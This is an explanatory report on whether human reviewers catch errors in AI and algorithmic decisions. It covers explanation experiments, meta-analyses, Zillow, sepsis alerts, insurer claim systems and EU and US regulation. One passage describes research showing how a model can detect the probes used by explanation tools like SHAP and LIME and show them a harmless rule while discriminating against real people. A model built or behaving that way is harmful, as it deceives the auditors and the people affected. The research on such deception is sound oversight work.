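For newcomers to AI, the text was about equally persuasive whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Spillner and colleagues did not run statistical tests on these subgroups. They also used a different model in the round with text and bar charts, so the format may not fully explain the higher switching rates there. But the newcomers' two figures come from the same round, and they don't suggest that reading the text helped newcomers tell good advice from bad.

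### Two explanations for the same recommendations

A stricter test keeps the recommendations fixed and changes only the reasons people see for them. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) ran such a test in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They recruited 600 people online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Six of the recommendations were wrong, and all six followed gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

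The researchers trained two models that agreed on all 14 biographies. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other used words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife". Participants saw highlights from one of the models or no highlights.

| Highlighted words | Perceived fairness, from 1 to 5 | Accuracy | Gap between women and men professors mislabeled as teachers |
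|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not asked | 59.5% | 19.3 points |
| Related to the job | 3.53 | 56.9% | Larger than 19.3 points |
| Related to gender | 2.54 | 58.0% | 9.7 points |

Participants rated the models a full point apart on fairness, although both made the same recommendations and mistakes. People who thought the system least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it fairest. Gallaga's University of Texas article, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points between the two kinds of highlights.

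The extra overrides did not make people more accurate. The differences in accuracy between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.26), and accepting every recommendation would have given 57.1% accuracy, about the same as each group achieved. The less fair people thought the system was, the more recommendations they overrode, both wrong and right, in a roughly constant ratio.

Whether the decisions became fairer depends on the definition of fairness. Gender-related highlights halved the gap in the last column, which is an improvement for an employer who wants errors to fall equally on women and men. But the gap shrank because people labeled more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not the labels were correct. This moved errors from one group to another and left the total about the same.

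The job-related highlights are more worrying for a bank or hospital because the reasons looked innocent, people overrode the model less, and the gap between women and men grew. In this experiment, a model without gendered words made exactly the same stereotyped errors as a model that relied on them, though many people take the absence of such words as a sign of fairness.

### Professionals who became less sure of themselves

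Explanations can also lower confidence. *Knowing (Not) to Know* found this in a study of experts who could delegate cases to an AI. In its first experiment, 149 German real estate agents each had four apartments to price. For each apartment, they chose whether to set the price themselves or leave it to the AI without seeing its estimate. Before choosing, some agents saw charts of how each feature, such as living space, affected the AI's prices on average. An estimate counted as right if it was within 10% of the listing price.

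| Measure | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of apartments agents expected to price correctly | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Share they did price correctly | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Share handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error of the combined prices | €335,426 | €183,929 |

Agents who saw the charts were still far too confident, but less so, and they handed the AI more of the apartments they would have priced badly. They would have done even better by handing it every apartment, since its average error was €113,524.

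The second experiment, in which people from finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans, gave a similar result on a smaller scale. The gap between expected and actual performance shrank from 11.8 to 4.2 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66%. Confidence fell most on the loans that people usually misjudge. It also fell, from 69.8% to 66.2%, on loans that about 80% of people get right, where participants were already underconfident.

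These results are compatible with the illusion that Chromik and colleagues found, because the lenders rated how well they understood a model, while the estate agents rated how well they could do their own job. An explanation that shows professionals an unfamiliar way of weighing the evidence could lead them to rate their understanding of the model higher and their own ability lower.

### How an explanation can hide what a model uses

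The explanations discussed so far were all meant to describe a model accurately. SHAP and similar methods are post hoc, meaning that they explain an existing model without changing it. The software varies the inputs, records how the output changes, and builds a simpler account of the pattern. This account is an approximation, and its fidelity is how closely it matches what the model does.

An explanation can have high fidelity without naming the input the model relies on. Suppose a lender's model rejects all 100 applicants from one ethnic group and accepts the other 900. Of those 100 people, 95 live in one postal district, along with 15 other applicants. The statement "the model rejects applicants from this district" correctly predicts the model's decision for 980 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 98%, even though it doesn't mention ethnicity.

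In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) developed a method for producing misleading explanations and showed in a user study that these could lead domain experts to trust a problematic model. The experts' knowledge of the subject did not reliably protect them, which makes sense if the stated reason was plausible and they could not see the real one.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can also fool the software that writes the explanation. SHAP and a similar method called LIME feed a model altered records to see how it responds, and many of these records look unlike any real applicant. A developer can build a model that recognizes the altered records and applies a harmless rule to them, so the software describes that rule even though the model applies a discriminatory one to real people.

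Later work has studied behavior rather than trust. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, Banovic and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can exaggerate a system's abilities and so make people rely on it more. In the experiment with biographies, people likewise overrode fewer recommendations when the highlighted words had no obvious link to gender. A vendor who hid a forbidden input could therefore expect fewer overrides as well as a better reputation.

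Explanations can hide a model's faults without anyone intending to deceive. In the insulin study, the rules that kept medically absurd reasons out of the explanations may also have hidden faults in the dosing model. For the same reason, a lender can't rule out discrimination by reading the reasons given for individual decisions.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

A single experiment can mislead if its task is unusual or its sample is small, so it helps to pool the results of many. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

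The same three researchers published a newer meta-analysis in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with system, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
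| Person with system, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, systems help people, but a person and a system together do worse than the better of the two alone. Both analyses support this, although the technology changed between them. The second row of the newer analysis is based on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI by itself.

The 2024 averages combine results that differ greatly between kinds of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did slightly better together (+0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant (p = 0.006). Reviewing a sepsis alert or a loan is a decision task, so the negative result is the relevant one.

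Whether the person or the system was better alone mattered even more. The combination outperformed both when the person was better (+0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, human review works worst on tasks that staff do less well than the system, which are the tasks where a hospital or lender has most reason to buy one.

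Neither explanations nor showing the system's confidence made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. This does not prove that they have no effect. The analysis compared experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and systems, and an average near zero can include explanations that helped and others that did harm.

The 2026 analysis did find larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. It is also weak evidence about sepsis scores or house valuations, because they excluded simple predictive models.

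Even if the link is real, it may not mean that explanations help people catch errors. People may accept more good advice, as the car buyers did, or the system may give better answers when it writes out its reasoning, as GPT-4 did in the radiology experiment. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to report how often people followed the system when it was wrong.

### Contesting decisions, learning and finding faults

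Defenders can reply that explanations have purposes other than catching errors on the spot. A rejected borrower may want grounds for a complaint, a trainee may want to learn, and a developer may want to find faults. There is less evidence for these uses than there is on accuracy, and it varies by use.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) gathered experts' opinions on explanations under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Some found SHAP charts confusing, and two thought they might mislead. One still expected the charts to be somewhat useful, because customers would know where to inquire further and could contest a decision "even if they do not understand the explanation". This is reasonable, since a borrower who sees that an old debt counted heavily can reply that they paid it off, but it is an opinion about what customers could do rather than evidence that such complaints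 have succeeded.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* tested whether people could tell what would have to change for the outcome to be different. Counterfactuals and models with a visible formula helped, but attributions did not, although people felt that they did. A borrower might learn from a list of weights that their income lowered their score, but not how much more income they would need. Counterfactuals also made people worse at working out how the model would treat other cases. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a lender should choose the form of explanation according to what the borrower needs to do with it.

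The charts did not significantly improve the estate agents' pricing, and the agents became no better at guessing what the AI would predict. Being able to ask questions may help users learn. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), one group discussed SHAP explanations with a language model. Their accuracy on a test of choosing between models rose from 48% to 60%, and their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.80 to 5.20. A control group, which had seen a different kind of attribution, improved on neither measure. Felt and tested understanding rose together on average in the discussion group, but individual scores varied widely.

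Developers are best placed to use explanations well, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did when they found a weakness in their pricing model by reading its coefficients. But technical training doesn't guarantee such scrutiny. Chromik and colleagues cite Kaur and colleagues' observation that even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them to find problems with the data or the model.

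Part of the trouble may be that explanations usually cover only the model's output. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, propose explaining every stage, including where the data came from, how the analysts set up the problem and how well the model performs. They list 112 questions users might ask and suggest using a language model to adapt the answers to a clinician or an engineer. Longer explanations would give busy reviewers even more to skim, but a hospital could learn from them that the developers had trained the model on the wrong target, such as the cost of care.

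## What records of systems in use show

In most of the experiments described so far, people used a system briefly and lost little or nothing if they accepted a bad answer. Hospitals, insurers and property companies keep records of what happens over months or years with real patients and real money. These records cover far more cases than any experiment, but they seldom show what would have happened without the system or without its reviewers.

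### How far prices follow Zillow's estimate

A homeowner who looks up a Zillow estimate before selling is in effect reviewing it, and can accept or ignore it. Comparing estimates with asking prices doesn't show how much owners rely on the estimates, because a good house tends to have a high estimate and a high asking price even if its owner has never seen the estimate.

Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, used three changes that Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019 to separate the effect of its estimates from the effects of the homes themselves and buyers' tastes. Suppose a new version gives more weight to garages. Estimates for homes with garages rise immediately, although neither the homes nor buyers' tastes have changed. If the owners of those homes then ask for more money, the higher estimate is the likely reason.

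The researchers saved copies of the Zillow pages for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks for two years. They needed these copies because Zillow recalculates its charts of past estimates with its newest algorithm, so the charts don't show the estimates a seller saw at the time.

| Effect of a 1% higher estimate | All of 2019 | About a month either side of each algorithm change |
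|---|---|---|
| On the asking price | +0.733% | +0.579% |
| On the sale price, for a given asking price | +0.081% | +0.097% |

On a $400,000 home, an estimate that is $10,000 too high would raise the asking price by about $7,300. If the estimate were still $10,000 too high after listing, it would add about $800 to the sale price at the same asking price. Buyers, who can tour the house before they bid, followed the estimate much less closely than sellers did.

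The figure for buyers is less certain. It comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require public disclosure of sale prices. When the researchers left out the June change to the algorithm, the effect fell to 0.054% and could have been due to chance.

### Whether an error spreads to other homes

Zillow uses asking and sale prices to estimate the value of similar homes. Malik and Manzoor found that when a home sold for $10,000 more, the estimates for about 25 similar homes rose by $2,000 or more. If an estimate that is too high raises one home's price, it can therefore raise later estimates too. This could in principle raise prices across a neighborhood, and the new sales would make the estimates seem accurate.

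Fu and colleagues simulated a market of 10,000 comparable homes. After 20 weeks, they raised the homes' value estimates by an average of 20%. Asking prices jumped, sale prices rose by less, and both returned to normal after about 60 weeks.

The error fades because each step passes on only part of it. Even if new estimates copied the change in asking prices, an error of 20% would shrink to 14.7% (20 × 0.733) in the first round of sales, 10.7% in the second and 7.9% in the third. Zillow also averages over many homes, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

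The researchers looked for the same pattern after March 2020, when the US government declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Homes already on the market had fixed asking prices, so the researchers used the ratio of sale price to asking price to measure how the shock had affected local demand. In postal districts where this ratio had unexpectedly risen, new sellers asked 4% to 5% more between May and August than sellers in districts where it had fallen. From September to December, the gap was 2% to 3% and no longer statistically significant. This fits the simulation, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the gap had closed completely.

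Zillow also hides some estimates, and Fu and colleagues found that it is more likely to hide those far from the asking price. This stops some errors from spreading, but it removes the disagreements that would give a buyer or seller the clearest reason to doubt the model.

### An estimate that looks more accurate than it is

An error that fades from prices can still distort the model's accuracy record. Zillow measures accuracy by comparing its estimates with sale prices, but sale prices partly follow the estimates. In the simplest case, a home would sell for a price P without any estimate, and the estimate E moves the sale price a fraction r of the way toward itself:

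sale price = P + r × (E − P)

measured error = E − sale price = (1 − r) × (E − P)

Suppose a home would have sold for $400,000 without an estimate, and the estimate is $440,000. Malik and Manzoor put the sale price's movement toward the estimate at 15% of the gap on average. The home then sells for $406,000, and the measured error is $34,000 instead of $40,000. If everyone followed the estimate completely, the measured error would be zero, however bad the estimate was.

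In their model, this distortion reinforces itself. As the measured error shrinks, the algorithm reports more confidence, so people rely on it more and the measured error shrinks again. In the extreme case, sale prices match the estimates exactly, and neither is related to what buyers would otherwise have paid.

That outcome depends on buyers and sellers taking the stated confidence at face value and on the platform never correcting it. In the market that Fu and colleagues observed, reliance was far from complete. With r at 15%, Zillow's published median error of 7.21% for unlisted homes would correspond to a true error of about 8.5%, a difference worth knowing about but too small to make the estimates useless.

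Malik and Manzoor also point to Zillow's June 2021 update. The average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41% in the three months after it, yet Zillow widened the range it displayed around each estimate from 22.69% to 24.66% of the home's value. They suggest the earlier ranges had been too narrow. Other changes in the update could also explain the wider ranges, and Malik and Manzoor don't treat this as proof of their model.

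The problem matters because a track record is one of the few things reviewers can use to judge how far to trust an output. A lender can avoid most of the distortion by testing its automated valuation model on sales where neither the buyer nor the seller had seen the estimate, if it can find enough of them.

### Gains for people who did not catch errors

An estimate can still help people who cannot check it. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, published in *Marketing Science*, found that Zillow's estimates benefited both buyers and sellers. The study used more than 4,000 homes listed in Pittsburgh in 2019, according to Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market*. Sellers' profits rose 4.2% on average. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what a home is worth to the buyer and what they pay for it, rose 5.4%.

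The researchers attribute the gains to lower uncertainty. A seller who has a reasonable estimate of a home's value can wait for a buyer who really wants the house, when they might otherwise have accepted an early low offer. The seller doesn't have to find mistakes in the estimate to benefit in this way.

The study found that Zillow's estimates narrow inequality, even though they are less accurate in poor neighborhoods. Buyers' surplus rose by 8.3% in poor neighborhoods and 6% in rich ones, because people in poor neighborhoods had less information to begin with. A lender that compared only the model's error rates would have drawn the wrong conclusion about who benefited more.

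These gains come from a model, since nobody could observe the 2019 Pittsburgh market without Zillow in it. The researchers left out bidding wars and assumed that the estimates were right on average, so their results don't cover systematic errors. The study is good evidence that a noisy estimate can be better than none, but it can't show that sellers knew when to ignore one.

### Why Zillow overpaid for homes

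From 2018, Zillow also bought homes directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them through a business called Zillow Offers. On November 2, 2021, it announced that it would close the business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more in the third quarter than it now expected to get back, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million in losses (Zillow Group, 2021). It bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

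The price Zillow paid for a house doesn't show what its algorithm had estimated, because people and other software could change the figure before Zillow made an offer. Even so, people often blame the failure of Zillow's home-flipping business simply on the algorithm. Lambert (2022), in *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*, blames a "trigger-happy algorithm" and gives the example of a house near Cincinnati. The owners asked for $338,500, Zillow paid $350,000, and three months later it sold the house for $329,000.

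At Zillow, more than 100 pricing analysts checked the algorithm's figures against comparable sales, according to *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021). A ruling in a shareholder lawsuit, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), summarizes the procedure as the shareholders' complaint described it. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate, and other models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021, Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without the expert.

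Accounts differ on how much the reviewers mattered. The Real Deal's *Humans vs machines* reports that Zillow relied mostly on its estimate and removed most human involvement. It also reports that Redfin, a rival, had specialists review every offer and inspectors visit every home.

At least three things could have made Zillow overpay, and they call for different kinds of review.

When Zillow bought homes to resell, it had to predict what they would sell for months later. In early 2021, its models underestimated how fast prices were rising, and its profits on home sales were more than twice what it had expected. By summer, price growth was slowing and the models were overestimating it. Chief executive Rich Barton said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". An analyst can use recent sales to correct an estimate of a home's current value, but has no special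 knowledge of future prices.

Companies that buy homes at a model's valuation risk adverse selection, because owners know about faults that a model can't detect, and those with the worst homes have the most reason to accept an average offer. Suppose a model values 100 similar homes at $400,000 each. Half are worth $420,000, and the other half have damp walls and are worth $380,000. The estimate is right on average, but if only the owners of the damp homes accept, the company loses $20,000 on every purchase. Finance professor Amit Seru describes this risk in *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021). A careful inspection could find the damp, but it would slow a business that depends on quick offers.

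Zillow was buying fewer homes than planned and had fallen behind its main competitor. Parker and Putzier report that it responded with a plan called Project Ketchup, which automatically added to the prices its analysts had suggested. One addition could be as much as 7%. Analysts found that the system routinely overrode their prices, and employees who complained were told it was working as intended. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, shareholders alleged that offers rose by an average of 4% to 8% between late spring and August 2021.

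The last of these causes, the choice to speed up purchases, doesn't require any error in the algorithm. Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, told analysts "we made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace". Barton later expected Zillow to resell its homes at a loss of 5% to 7%, about the same size as the alleged increase in offers.

That match doesn't prove that the increases caused the whole loss. The models' offers had been too low in the spring, so part of the increase may have brought them up to market value. Zillow also struggled to find contractors for repairs, which left it with unsold homes as the market cooled. Each side in the lawsuit also had a reason to prefer its own explanation. Unpredictable prices reflected less badly on Zillow's managers, while hidden price increases supported the shareholders' claim that the company had misled them.

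The courts have not settled the question. The rulings attached to Zillow's Supreme Court petition decided only that the shareholders could sue as a group (Zillow Group, 2026). On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to end the case (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The agreement still needed a judge's approval.

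If the reporting is right, the analysts did much of what a good reviewer should do. They compared the estimates with other sales, noticed that the company was paying too much, and complained. But they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because the software changed their prices after they had finished. An experiment that measured only whether analysts could spot an inflated price would not have detected this lack of power.

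### A sepsis model that missed two cases in three

Hospital records can reveal errors that no nurse or doctor could see at the bedside. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model.

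The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the AUC in the Michigan records was 0.63.

| Outcome at an alert threshold of 6 | Hospital stays |
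|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 |
| Sepsis with an alert | 843 |
| Sepsis without an alert | 1,709 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. In 183 stays, or one in every 38 with an alert, it flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. A nurse could therefore respond carefully to dozens of patients before finding one whom the alert might have helped.

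Reviewing the alerts more carefully could have reduced the harm from false alarms, but it could not have found the 1,709 missed cases, which triggered no alert. Staff had to find those patients by ordinary clinical observation. The model may have made this harder if staff were reassured by the absence of an alert, though the study did not test that.

A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that the model's accuracy depended on what doctors had already done. It examined more than 77,000 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the study also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the AUC fell to about chance.

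Epic has since rebuilt the model, but the 2026 evaluation of the second version found that health systems still needed very different alert thresholds. A nurse can't tell from individual alerts whether the local threshold is right, so each hospital has to check it against its own records.

Other sepsis alerts have more encouraging records. Boussina and colleagues found that deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after emergency departments at the University of California San Diego introduced an alert. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care may have contributed. The result also reflects the whole process, including the model, the nurses' responses and the treatment that followed, so it can't show whether the nurses caught the model's mistakes.

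### A bias that appeared only when researchers compared groups

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used records to find a fault that was even harder to see in a single case. They examined an algorithm that selected patients for extra help with complex health needs. It predicted each patient's future health care costs, and the hospital used this prediction to measure how much help the patient needed.

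The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

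A doctor who looked at one Black patient with a moderate score would have seen nothing obviously wrong. The researchers needed thousands of scores, a separate measure of health, and each patient's race to find the pattern.

The hospital asked doctors to consider patients whose scores were high but below the level for automatic selection. The doctors' choices corrected only a small part of the bias. The measured bias fell far more, by 84%, when the researchers and the manufacturer trained a version of the algorithm to predict a different target, a combination of health and cost.

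### Reviews that took about a second

Records can also show whether a review took place. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described PxDx, a system at the health insurer Cigna, in the ProPublica investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The software checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. A company doctor could reject claims that failed this check in batches.

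According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Nobody can open and judge a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors were signing off on the software's decisions without reviewing the files.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system speeds up payment for routine claims and does not deny anyone care because it operates after treatment. The short review time shows that the doctors could not have caught the cases in which the rule was mistaken, but it doesn't show that the rejections were wrong, since a simple rule can be correct in most cases. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed parts of a lawsuit over the system to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

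The allegations about UnitedHealth concern pressure on reviewers rather than speed. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a model, nH Predict, to forecast how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving the hospital. Families of patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the forecasts in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for care. UnitedHealth denies this and says the tool only guides planning, while medical staff make coverage decisions.

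Ross and Herman (2023), writing for the health news site STAT, described a target that required employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the model's forecast. For an average forecast of 17 days, that is a margin of about four hours. An employee with this target might see that a patient needed another week and still have a strong reason not to say so.

The lawsuit also alleges that the model has an error rate of 90%, based on patients winning about nine in ten of their appeals. This is weak evidence because, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average. Out of 10,000 refusals, there would be 20 appeals, 18 of them successful, which doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. The low appeal rate suggests that the company could not have learned much about its errors by waiting for patients to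 complain.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims but let the families pursue the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurance documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the ruling let the lawsuit continue without establishing what the company had done.

### Testing discretion inside a working business

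These records show how analysts work under conditions that a short experiment would struggle to reproduce, such as having a hundred colleagues, a purchasing target and software that raises their prices after they finish work. They also show how often a system fails in normal use.

Records of failures are easier to find than records of successful review. When an analyst corrects a bad price before Zillow makes an offer, there is no loss to investigate, and a newspaper is unlikely to report the correction. Even complete records would show only the final decision in each case, not what would have happened without the analyst. Experimenters can estimate the difference the analyst makes by assigning some cases to a different procedure.

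In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran a randomized experiment with lenders making real credit decisions. All the lenders received credit limits from a machine-learning model, but only a randomly chosen group had a slider to adjust them. That group had better credit results than the rest. Random assignment makes it unlikely that better lenders or safer customers explain the difference.

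The likely reason is that the lenders knew things about their customers that were missing from the model's data, as did the people who saw photographs of the houses they were pricing. The slider also gave them a simple way to use that knowledge, and their adjustments took effect. Zillow's analysts reportedly had such knowledge too, but the company's software raised whatever price they chose.

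## What laws and regulators ask of reviewers

To guard against a faulty model, lawmakers can require a person to examine each case or require the organization to test the model on many cases. A nurse can notice that a chart contains another patient's lab result, but only someone with the hospital's records can find poor calibration or bias against a group. The rules also differ in what an organization gains legally by adding a reviewer.

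| Rule | Who does the checking | What adding a reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems | Mainly the person using the system | Nothing about whether the system is "high-risk"; if it is, people must be able to oversee it |
| US medical device law | The health professional | Software can escape device regulation if the professional can review the basis for its advice |
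| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A person at the company | A restriction on automated decisions no longer applies, if that person has a real part in the decision |
| The US rule on automated valuation models (AVMs) | The lender | Usually nothing, because the lender must test the model either way |

### Oversight of high-risk systems in Europe

The AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk because of their use. These uses include judging a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. Leaseurope's *When is Artificial Intelligence High Risk?* (2025) notes that software for detecting financial fraud is an exception to the credit category. According to the Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), other systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of them,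 that need an assessment by an outside body. Many medical devices fall into this second group.

House valuation is not on the list of high-risk uses, which is exhaustive according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A valuation tool could still be covered as part of a larger system that scores the borrower, because the Commission would treat modules that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system.

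The draft also says that a provider (the company that supplies the system) can't avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. That involvement counts only if it helps show that the software does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a person's assessment.

Article 14 of the Act sets out what human oversight requires. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

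- understand what it can and can't do, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

An inspector can easily check that a stop button works, but it is much harder to guarantee that users will notice unexpected performance. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, only six of 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system's performance had declined. Article 14 also aims to protect fundamental rights, but in the study of 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals, participants followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one.

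People can also be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received flawed advice still did worse. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can display a warning, but the hospital decides how many alerts each nurse handles. Another article of the Act does require the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

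Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", but does not define the word. A regulator could accept a clear display, a training course and an override button as proof of effective oversight, or could ask for evidence that overseers correct more outputs than they make worse. Only the second reading would address the failures seen in the experiments.

None of this applies yet to most of these systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the European Union's high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review reports that the date for listed uses, including credit assessment, moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028.

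Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model it bought in November 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

Under the same amendments, employers must take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it. Organizations that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Obermeyer and colleagues needed each patient's race to find the bias in the health care algorithm, and a European hospital looking for a similar fault would need comparable data.

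### Software whose basis a doctor can review

In the United States, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. It must also support a professional's decision about a patient's care, work with medical information such as symptoms and test results, and not analyze medical images or signals.

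The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency reads these conditions. To meet the last one, it recommends that developers tell the professional:

- which patients and users the software is for
- which inputs it needs, and how to obtain them
- how the developers built and tested it, on what data, and with what results
- what is known and unknown about this patient, including missing or unexpected values.

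The information the FDA recommends giving doctors goes far beyond a list of weights. A doctor who sees that a lab value is missing can look for it, and one who learns that the developers tested the software on few older patients has a reason to be careful with an 85-year-old. The FDA also recommends putting the most important information first to avoid overload. Overload was one suspected reason that showing people the model's coefficients did harm in the New York apartment experiments.

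Small differences in purpose or presentation can determine whether the FDA regulates the software:

| FDA does not intend to regulate it as a device | FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Ranks cancer drugs, and provides full reports of the studies and identifies those that best match the patient | Ranks depression treatments without providing either |
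| Suggests more frequent mammograms based on family history, earlier results and a gene test, and explains its basis | Lists options after a mammogram without adequately disclosing its inputs or the variables that mattered most |

Under the FDA's guidance, software that issues sepsis alerts is a medical device. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. The agency has thus accepted that having a trained nurse present is not a sufficient safeguard for this kind of software. It has not said exactly when a decision becomes urgent. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) traces this uncertainty back to the 2022 version of the guidance.

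Programs that read X-rays or photographs of moles are also devices, no matter how clear their explanations are. Software that advises patients is a device too, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. The law therefore gives considerable weight to domain knowledge.

The exemption depends on whether the software is designed to let doctors review the basis for a recommendation, but a doctor can see that basis and still follow bad advice. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can use the information, but it doesn't ask how many errors those users catch. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, none of the explanations clearly protected clinicians from wrong recommendations. Full study reports might protect them better, but the experiment did not test such reports.

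### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract. In such cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

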